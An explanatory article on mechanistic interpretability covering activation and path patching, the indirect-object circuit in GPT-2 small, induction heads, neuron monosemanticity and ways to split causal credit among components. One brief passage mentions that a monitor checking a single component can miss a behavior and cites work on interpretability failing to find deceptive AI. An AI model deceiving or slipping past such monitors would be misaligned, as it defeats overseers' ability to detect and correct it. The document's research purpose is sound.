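# Crediting a Neural Network's Behavior to One Clear Component or to Many Partial Ones

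## Components, interventions and a small example

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Much of this work is localization, in which researchers pick a behavior, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the network that produce it. They often find one part that does a recognizable job on nearly every input, along with several others that help a little, help only on some inputs, or start to help only after the first is removed. The standard measurements can support crediting the behavior either to the one part or to the whole group, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the network works inside.

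### The residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Researchers call these scores logits, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities.

Between the text and the logits, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, at each position in the row. The vector starts as a code for the token and its place, and every layer adds something to it. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The heads carry information between positions, while the MLP block works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual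 stream. It is simply the starting code plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

*stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of its 12 heads + output of its MLP block*

Nothing in this scheme overwrites anything. A later part can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

At each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and the weights add up to one. A head "attends" to a word when the weight there is large. The head then adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to their weights, passes the sum through a learned matrix that keeps some of the content, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The head can therefore copy information from one position to another, and the weights that select the positions are separate from the matrix that selects the content.

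The heads within a layer work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues stress that their outputs are simply added together. That makes a head a convenient unit for experiments, since a researcher can change one without affecting the other 11 in its layer. Later layers may still be affected, because they read from the stream.

The model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get the logits. Because the vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum (apart from a rescaling step just before the multiplication), so we can calculate how much each head added to it. This amount doesn't include the head's effect on the logit through other heads.

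### One task and one score

The best-known test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small completes thousands of such sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

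The main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, since e^3.56 is roughly 35. The right name's average probability was only 49%, but many other words can also follow "gave a drink to".

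Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for preferring this score. First, the effect of a component that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out, leaving only what separates Mary from John. Second, the score fits the additive structure of the residual stream, so a head that always writes one unit in Mary's favor adds one unit to the logit difference, whatever the other heads write. Assigning partial credit requires this kind of consistent scale, which probabilities don't provide. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

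### Removing and replacing

Researchers find out what a head contributes by changing its output and observing the effect on the score. In the simplest version, called ablation, they replace the output with something uninformative and measure how much the score drops.

The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a constant, which zero also removes. They used an average instead. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name had been repeated, which helps with the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammatical form but three unrelated names. The head's output then still carries information about the grammar, but not the information that singles out one name as the answer.

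Replacing a component's output with its average can also cause problems. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relays an example in which a component's outputs all lie on a circle, so their mean lies at the center, where none of the actual outputs are. The rest of the network then receives an input unlike anything from training, and the score may drop more for that reason than because information was lost. The third option, resampling, avoids this by inserting the output that the same head produced on a different, comparable sentence.

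Activation patching generalizes the idea. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs. First, run the model on an original prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store what each component puts out. Second, run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in the one respect of interest, "The Colosseum is in". Third, run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that component carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The size of the move, as a fraction of the whole distance, is

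*effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD original − LD corrupted)*

where LD is the logit difference, Paris minus Rome. Suppose it is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75. Zero means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the original behavior in full. The recipe has lasted: *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still teaches two prompts and three passes.

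Patching can only reveal the parts of a network that handle what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the parts that handle the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one about the same building finds the parts that handle the language.

One can also run the experiment in the other direction, corrupting one component in an original run to see whether the behavior breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating this as the mirror image of restoring a component in a corrupted run. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient for the behavior in that setting, while corrupting tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in an original run changes nothing because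 the other still works. If the answer needs both components, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

### The circuit for the names

Using tools like these, Wang and colleagues picked out 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. They call the result a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a given behavior. By their account, the circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Three of the seven classes carry out most of this procedure.

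*Duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream, along with the fact that the token is repeated.

The four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), in layers 7 and 8 counting from zero, act at the final word, "to". They attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output steers the next group of heads away from John. Using patching, Wang and colleagues found that this output carries both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and that position has the larger effect. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences in which the identity, the position or both were misleading. The logit difference, normally 3.55 on these sentences, fell to 1.77 when the identity was wrong and to −0.99 when the position was wrong. With both wrong it reached −3.16,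 meaning the model favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary.

*Name-mover heads* also act at "to". The three heads, in layers 9 and 10, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name and copy it toward the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by feeding names through each head's copying matrix as if the head had attended to them perfectly. The name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head.

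A name mover is a good example of a clean component, one that performs a single recognizable operation on most inputs where it is active. Of the other classes of heads in the circuit, two help detect the repetition by another route, one makes the right name less likely, and one consists of backups that take over when the name movers are disabled. Many of these heads are better described as partial contributors, because their effect is weak, limited to some inputs, or secondary to their other work.

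This account leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues did not study closely. They found that the model could still do the task when they removed any one block after the first, but not when they removed all of those blocks together. Someone who tested the blocks only one at a time would have ruled out nearly all of them as contributors.

### Three heads

Testing every combination of 26 heads would take about 67 million runs, but a hypothetical example with three heads is small enough to write out in full. In this example, heads A, B and C are each either active, keeping their output from the original prompt, or inactive, getting their output from the corrupted prompt. The score is a logit difference, shifted and scaled so that it is 0 when all three heads are inactive and 10 when all three are active.

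| Active heads | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 8 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | 9 |
| A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

A looks like the mechanism because it recovers 8 of the 10 points alone, and B and C together add only 2 once A is active. Suppose A also does something easy to describe, like copying a name, while what B and C do is hard to describe. Most people would write up A and mention B and C in a footnote.

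Removing head A from the intact model lowers the score from 10 to 6, so more than half of the behavior remains without it. Restoring A alone adds 8 points, while removing A alone subtracts only 4. Both results are correct, and they differ because A's contribution overlaps with those of B and C. When A is inactive, B and C add 3 points each and 6 together, but once A is active, either of them alone adds only 1 point because A has already supplied most of what they would contribute.

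The credit assigned to the heads also does not add up to the 10 points of the behavior. Restoring the heads one at a time gives 8, 3 and 3 points, for a total of 14. Removing them one at a time gives 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 6.

A cruder score would hide the disagreement, and an arbitrary choice of threshold might settle it. Suppose a researcher records only whether the model answers correctly, and a correct answer requires 7 points. A combination then passes exactly when it includes A, so A gets all the credit. If a correct answer requires only 5 points, B and C pass without A, which makes A dispensable.

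Component A is close to sufficient for the behavior but far from necessary. Real models also show the opposite pattern. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters for heads specific to skills such as arithmetic and writing code. Zeroing as few as five heads cut performance on the skill by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Yet when they kept the task-specific heads and knocked out most of the others, the model did poorly. Those heads are necessary but far from sufficient, a distinction that a phrase like "the math heads" obscures.

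The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove a behavior. Deleting A leaves 6 points of it. Deleting all three heads would remove the rest, but might damage whatever else B and C do. Side effects are a concern even with very small edits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes changing one small piece of a language model's weights to make every emoticon come out as a surprised face, and compares how well the edit does this with how much it changes the model's other predictions.

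The same overlap causes problems for monitoring, because a monitor that checks only A will miss any input where B and C produce the behavior without A. Explaining the behavior as "A copies the name" also implies that the model should fail without A, which it mostly does not. Nanda (2025) raises the general form of this worry in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asking "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" about attempts to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception.

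## What it means to say that one component does it

"Head A copies the name" is ambiguous. It can mean that copying names is all head A does. This is a claim about the head, specifically its selectivity, or how much of what it does belongs to one job. To check it, a researcher has to watch the head across many kinds of text. The sentence can also mean that head A is the reason the model copies the name. This is a claim about the behavior, specifically the head's share of credit, or how much of the behavior depends on it. A researcher can check this on one kind of text but has to intervene on many components.

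A component can have either property without the other. GPT-2 small's first MLP block has a large share of the credit for the name task but almost no selectivity. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it was the only MLP block the model needed for the task, yet it processes every token of every text the model reads, and nobody would describe it as the part that handles indirect objects.

Fact recall shows the opposite combination, in which most of the neurons involved have a recognizable role but no single one deserves much of the credit. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but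 that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

The two claims are easy to confuse because the same experiment tends to suggest both. A researcher finds a head through its effect on a set of prompts, then sees a neat pattern in where it attends on those prompts. The pattern looks like evidence that the head has only one job and that no other head does that job.

### Induction heads and their other jobs

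The longest-running argument about selectivity concerns induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Harriet Vane" has appeared and "Harriet" appears again, an induction head at the second "Harriet" attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the logit of "Vane". Elhage and colleagues described how a two-layer model does this. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses those marks to find the match.

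The term "induction head" later acquired a second meaning. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post, distinguishes the two-layer mechanism from a purely behavioral definition based on two scores. Researchers give the model a random string of tokens, repeat it, and measure how much attention the head puts on the token it should copy and how much its output favors that token. A head in a large model can qualify on these scores alone, whatever its mechanism.

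A string of random tokens contains almost nothing for a head to exploit except repetition. The post's author suspects that some heads do complicated processing on natural text and use induction only when random tokens leave them no other pattern to use. Some heads that score well on random tokens also track words across a sentence and its translation, where the word order differs, which nobody could have predicted from the scores.

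GPT-2 small's name circuit is another example. Two of its name movers are in the top 10% of heads on both induction scores, along with two heads that Wang and colleagues classify as induction heads. Judged by the scores, all four heads are of one kind, but they do different work in the name task. The induction heads help detect the repeated name and pass their result to the S-inhibition heads, while the name movers write the answer.

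Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on the original induction-head research, defended the simple description in a forum exchange. Another commenter had suggested that the induction story itself only described what part of a model does on particular text, since the same heads also do an unspecified amount of other things. Olah moderately disagreed, and thought that "most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads". He acknowledged that his evidence was thin, since he had only looked informally at how the heads behaved on many random examples from the data.

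Researchers call a component monosemantic if it has one meaning or job, and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones. Olah argued that "mostly monosemantic" is good enough for most work on circuits. If a head's side jobs are small, the weights connecting it to other circuits should be proportionally small, those circuits will interfere only mildly, and a naive analysis will still be broadly correct. Olah also conceded that a monosemantic head is hard to tell from a slightly polysemantic one with a strong main job, and that induction heads could well be slightly polysemantic.

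There is one more distinction in the exchange that I'd expect most readers to need later, though it sounds like a quibble.

A component that does more than its label says does not necessarily do unrelated things. Olah gives the example of a neuron that is said to detect golden retrievers but turns out to detect floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds of dog. The description was wrong, but the neuron still detects only one feature.

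The best-known warning on the other side also comes from Olah, in the same series of comments. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as input, and soon found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. Those explanations failed on the full training data because the components were "often primarily doing other things". This left Olah much more worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of prompts than about incomplete ones.

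These two positions are compatible because they rest on different data. Olah's view of induction heads came from random samples of ordinary text, while the failed explanation of arithmetic came from arithmetic prompts. If a component has a main function across broad data, that can remain its main function even after researchers find a few minor ones. But a function found only on narrow prompts might not be the main one.

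Narrow prompts are much less of a problem for measuring a component's share of credit. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates are a reasonable basis for estimating how much the name movers contribute to the model's output on similar sentences, but not for determining their function.

### Heads on ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) made the broad check more systematic in *HeadVis*. HeadVis is an Anthropic tool that shows where a head attends and what it writes across a wide sample of text. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, and earlier studies of particular tasks had already described the roles of two of the heads they examined.

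One was a "line width" head, which attends from each line break to the previous one and helps the model work out how long the current line is. On ordinary text, the head also attends from "776" back to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits into those two pieces. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

Luger and colleagues tested whether the head itself treats these cases differently by collecting its internal vectors at the token pairs where it wrote most and plotting them along the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviors formed separate clusters, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things. Even then, the label "years" was slightly inaccurate, because the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that none of the examples had revealed.

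The other head had been labeled as picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seems to find content that the model has already marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to mention it. Choosing option B is one case of this. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, so the earlier label would be a golden-retriever mistake. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they can't yet describe what the head does precisely enough to test the description against every example.

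A head that deals with places shows how narrow prompts can make part of a head's function look like all of it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all in this country", with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own. From this result alone, the head would look like an odd-one-out detector. But on ordinary text, some of the head's examples weren't about places, and others involved places from the same region with no odd one out. The mechanism is real, but Luger and colleagues think it is only part of what the head does with places.

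All of these cases start with a head and count its jobs, but a job may also have no head of its own. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the correct computation is known in advance. Each sequence depends on several independent hidden factors, and the model has to keep a separate running prediction for each. Although the models represent the factors in perpendicular parts of the residual stream, they only sometimes use a separate head for each factor. In other cases, several heads combine to handle one factor, or one head contributes to several.

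The heads' outputs add up, and the task constrains only the total. Suppose a model needs to write 2 units for one factor and 2 for another. One head can write (2, 0) and another (0, 2), or both can write (1, 1). Either way, later layers read the same sum, (2, 2). Someone inspecting the heads would call the first pair clean and the second muddled, even though the model computes the same result.

It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention behaviors are spread over several heads in a way that leaves no single head understandable alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large model. They don't count as an example a group of line-breaking heads that together produce a complex behavior, because each head is understandable on its own. That group is closer to the case of the facts, in which several understandable parts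 share the credit.

### Neurons as the unit

If heads are sometimes the wrong unit, a smaller unit may be cleaner. One candidate is the weight pieces in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of which controls emoticons. An older candidate is individual neurons, which most researchers had given up on because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, one combination for each concept.

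In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the apparent messiness of neurons is mostly a misreading. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, neurons look messy in large part because they first detect one pattern and then extend to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

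Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a rough figure, since it depends on how weak an activation must be to ignore and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories of other voyages, and it is a judgment call whether those responses are separate functions or marginal cases of the same function. Olah had the same difficulty with induction heads.

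Researchers disagree about neurons partly because some look at their inputs and others at their outputs. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which is to add "John" in both cases. When they looked at outputs, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

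For credit, the output seems to me the more useful end to look at,

 because later layers receive only what the neuron writes.

Heads also differ from neurons in that a head with several unrelated jobs could get all the credit for each one, while a neuron with several unrelated meanings has to share the credit for each. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head writes in many directions, so it can put the results of different jobs in different places, and later layers can tell them apart by reading that head alone. A neuron writes in a single direction, so later layers would need other neurons to work out which meaning applied.

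Knowing that individual neurons have clear uses tells us little about how many of them a behavior needs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one kind of use or one that far outweighs the rest, though some are genuinely polysemantic. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as the learned features many researchers had adopted in their place.

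A small percentage of a model's neurons can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from November 2026, took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything that goes into predicting a token, so they don't show that any one behavior needs that many neurons, and they don't test Cammarata's 90%. But they do show that a model could consist almost entirely of clean neurons and still spread its work over a great many of them.

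### A clean part may do very little

A clear description of what a component does is not evidence that it has a large causal effect. An attention pattern shows which words a head attends to, but the pattern would look the same if the head attended to exactly the right word and then wrote almost nothing, or wrote something that no later layer used.

Tigges and colleagues' ablation showed that, on any given token, the model can do nearly as well without 92.2% of its neuron activations, including those of many neurons with good descriptions. They also found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better a short description predicts its firing. A good description therefore helps identify which neurons to examine, but only an intervention can show whether the model needs a particular neuron for the answer at hand.

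The induction scores have a similar gap, because a head can score high for one kind of influence but matter to the task through another. One of the scores measures how much a head's output directly favors the copied token, but in the name task the induction heads matter because other heads read their output.

### Necessity, sufficiency and responsibility

Interventions raise the same problem as the three-head example, where head A is close to sufficient but far from necessary. Setting a pass mark makes both terms exact, because the behavior then either occurs or doesn't. A head is sufficient if the model passes with only that head active, and necessary if the model fails when only that head is inactive.

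With a pass mark of 7, A is both necessary and sufficient. At 5 it is only sufficient, and at 9 it is only necessary. B is neither at any of these marks, which seems to understate its role at 5, where B and C together can pass without A.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a finer measure in 2004, in *Responsibility and Blame*. Their standard illustration is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, no single vote mattered, yet it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible for the result. Any one supporter would have been decisive if five others had switched sides, so Chockler and Halpern give each supporter a responsibility of 1/6. In general,

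*degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)*

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the component decisive. Those changes have to leave the outcome as it was, so that changing the component itself is what tips it. If no set of changes would make the component decisive, its responsibility is zero.

With all three heads active, the model scores 10 and passes, since the pass mark is 5. Deactivating A leaves 6, which is still a pass, so A isn't decisive while B and C are active. If B is deactivated first, the score is 9, a pass, and deactivating A as well lowers it to 3, a fail. One other change made A decisive, so k is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. If A is deactivated first, the score is 6, a pass, and deactivating B as well lowers it to 3, so B's responsibility is also 1/2. C's is the same, because deactivating C always gives the same score as deactivating B.

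With a pass mark of 7, deactivating A alone causes a fail, so k is 0 and A's responsibility is 1. Only A affects the result at this mark, so B's responsibility is 0. The same reasoning for the remaining pass marks gives the following table.

| Pass mark | What it takes to pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 3 | any one head | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| above 3, up to 6 | A, or B and C together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
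| above 6, up to 8 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 8, up to 9 | A and at least one other | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| above 9, up to 10 | all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network is the same in every row. At a standard of 7, A is the mechanism and B is irrelevant, but at 5 or 10 they are equally responsible. As the standard rises, B's responsibility goes from 1/3 to 1/2, drops to 0, and then rises to 1.

The responsibility measure captures something that single removals miss. If a model forgets a fact only when at least 20 neurons are removed together, a researcher who removed them one at a time would see no effect and conclude that none is involved. The measure gives each of the 20 a responsibility of 1/20, which fairly describes clean parts that share credit.

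Chockler and Halpern's formula also ignores how often a head matters, because it depends only on the nearest setting of the other heads in which that head makes the difference between failing and passing. With a pass mark of 5, A and B tie at 1/2, although A can pass alone and B can't. A makes the difference in three of the four possible settings of the other two heads, and B in only one. Shapley values instead average over all the orders in which the heads could be added. Even finding the nearest setting can take a lot of computation, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three.

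Researchers often set a pass mark without meaning to when they score a model on whether it gets the answer right. The pass mark is then a logit difference of zero, and its position on the 0-to-10 scale depends on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, zero falls at 5, and A and B get equal credit. If the two values are 2 and −6, zero falls at 7.5, and A gets all the credit.

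## Path patching and the difference between direct and indirect effects

The table for the three-head example gives a score for every combination of heads but does not show how the heads are connected. At least two different networks would produce exactly those scores.

In the first network, heads A, B, and C are all in the same layer. A writes 8 units toward the right answer, and B and C write 3 each. A later MLP block adds these up, keeping the first 8 units of the sum and a third of anything beyond that. With all three heads active, the sum is 14 and the score is 8 + 6/3 = 10.

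The second network has no such block. A writes its 8 units directly to the output, and B and C are in a later layer and read what A wrote. B and C each write 3 units when A is inactive but only 1 when A is active, so the total with A active is again 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.

Removing A causes a loss of 4 points in both networks, but for different reasons. In the second network, A's own 8 points disappear, and B and C make up 4 of them. The loss of 8 is A's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through other attention heads. The gain of 4 through B and C is its indirect effect, and the net loss of 4 is its total effect. In the first network, the direct and total effects are both a loss of 4, because A's influence passes only through an MLP block, which counts as a direct path under this definition.

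Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases involving components A and B. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching one whole component at a time, such as an attention head, gives the same results in both cases, so it can't show whether A has a direct connection to the output. To find out, a researcher has to patch that connection and leave the rest of A's influence alone.

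### Swapping one route at a time

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It needs an original input, an altered input, a sender (the head under study) and a receiver (the place where its influence might arrive). The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the altered input and store what every head puts out.
2. Do the same on the original input.
3. Run the original input again with the sender's output from the altered run. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP blocks and rescaling steps recompute. Record what arrives at the receiver.
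4. Run the original input once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference is the effect of that route.

The third run isolates the route by holding the other heads fixed, so the sender's change can't travel through them, though it can still travel through MLP blocks. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. In the second network above, patching A's route to the output leaves B and C at 1 unit each, so the score drops from 10 to 2, showing A's full direct effect of 8 points.

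### Tracing the names backward

For the name task, Wang and colleagues took the altered sentences from their set with three unrelated names per sentence, and averaged each effect over more than 200 sentence pairs. They started at the output and worked backward.

The first search patched each head's route to the logits at the final word, "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads favor the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply increased it, so these two work against the right name.

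A large effect shows that a head matters but not what it does. To find out what the heads do, Wang and colleagues used the copying test described earlier, in which the three positive heads scored above 95%. When they repeated the test with the sign of the copying matrix flipped, the two negative heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative heads therefore appear to do the reverse of copying, lowering the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

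Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary. An attention head has three kinds of input. The query comes from the current position and the keys from the positions it might attend to, and together they determine the attention weights. The values supply the content that the head then copies. Wang and colleagues focused on the queries. They set the values aside because the name movers seemed simply to copy names, and they doubted that Mary's key contained much about the task because "Mary" comes early in the sentence.

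Wang and colleagues identified the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) by patching paths into the name movers' queries. When they patched the paths from all four heads together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

Repeating the procedure for the S-inhibition heads' values identified four more heads, two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, all acting at the second "John". Making these four heads' outputs carry misleading information about the repeated name's position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing which name was repeated, but not where, had less than 8% of the effect. Tracing one step further back, through the induction heads' keys, identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which mostly attend to the previous token.

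This kind of search can refute a claim about one connection. If patching a route changes nothing, the sender doesn't matter to that receiver through that route, on those sentences, while the rest of the model works normally. The last condition is important. Wang and colleagues' first search missed the backup name movers, which became prominent only when they repeated the search with the name movers disabled. Searching one sender at a time can't rule out that another head could do the same job, or show that the list of heads is complete.

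### Testing a whole set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the technique into a test of a complete hypothesis. The researcher claims that only certain routes from input to output matter, then gives those routes the original input and all the others the altered input. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

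The difficulty is that routes share parts. In a network with two layers, the input can reach the output by skipping both layers, by passing through either one, or by passing through both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every shared part until each of the four routes has its own copy of the input, which they can change separately. They then calculate

*proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only unlisted routes get the altered input) / (average change when all routes get it)*

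They tried this on induction in a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. The standard account has one previous-token head in the first layer and, in this model, two induction heads in the second. For this experiment, they defined 0% as the result of treating every route through the two induction heads as unimportant. On that scale, the standard account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction loss.

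Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added routes, which raised the proportion to 48.6% when the induction heads could also receive a token's identity after first-layer heads had processed it, and to 55.2% when they could match up to three recent tokens instead of one. Some of the remainder came from a second behavior of one head, which they called "parroting". The head raises the probability of words that have already appeared and are of a kind that tends to recur, whether or not the preceding word matches. Adding routes for parroting brought the total to 73.5%.

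The test can refute the claim that a list of routes is enough to explain a behavior, but it is much weaker at detecting that a sufficient list leaves something out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behavior that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With nine voters, any five explain 100% of the behavior. There are 126 ways to choose five, and each gives no credit to the other four components. Adding those four wouldn't improve the score, so a preference for shorter lists keeps them out. The test also doesn't reject a list for being too long, since a list of every route explains 100% by definition.

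A good average can also hide failures on rare inputs. If researchers compare average scores instead of averaging the size of the change on each input, gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out this weakness in how Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model.

### Credit along a chain

Suppose head S steers head W toward the right word, W copies that word to the output, and the score of 10 depends on both. W's direct effect is 10 and S's is 0. Each head's total effect is 10, because removing either one reduces the score to 0. The direct effects add up to the actual score, but only because S gets no credit. Using total effects credits S, but the sum is 20, and it would be 30 with a third necessary head in the chain.

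The name circuit has the same structure. The S-inhibition heads show almost no direct effect on the logits, yet misleading outputs from those four heads were enough to make the model favor John. The name movers write the answer, but what they write depends on where other heads make them attend. A ranking by direct effect would miss this dependence and suggest that the name movers do the task almost alone.

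For the same reason, the effect of a single patch isn't a share of the behavior, even when it is reported as a percentage. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) restored one head of GPT-2 small at a time in sentences whose two names had been swapped. Restoring head 9.9 recovered 17.4% of the distance between the corrupted and original logit differences, about 1.2 of 6.9 points. Mahale added this to the figures for five other heads and reported that the six "account for" 61.4% of the logit difference, leaving 38.6% to the rest of the model.

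That sum counts some percentage points twice. Two of the six are the S-inhibition heads 8.10 and 7.3, at 12.3% and 10.3%. Restoring 8.10 helps largely by redirecting the name movers, so part of its 12.3% reaches the output through heads such as 9.9. But the 9.9 output that Mahale restored came from the original run, where the S-inhibition heads had already directed 9.9's attention to the right name. The 17.4% for 9.9 therefore includes some of the S-inhibition heads' effect.

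Such a sum can exceed 100%, and in the three-head example it is 140%. When Mahale ablated the six heads together, the logit difference fell by only 22% on average. Mahale attributes the gap between 22% and 61.4% to backup mechanisms. The two figures come from different experiments, and neither is the six heads' share of the behavior.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit to show that restoring one component can also restore the effects of the components before it. In this circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behavior, because its stored activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. Someone who only restored components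 would therefore credit the neuron with the whole behavior, but corrupting components would show that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary.

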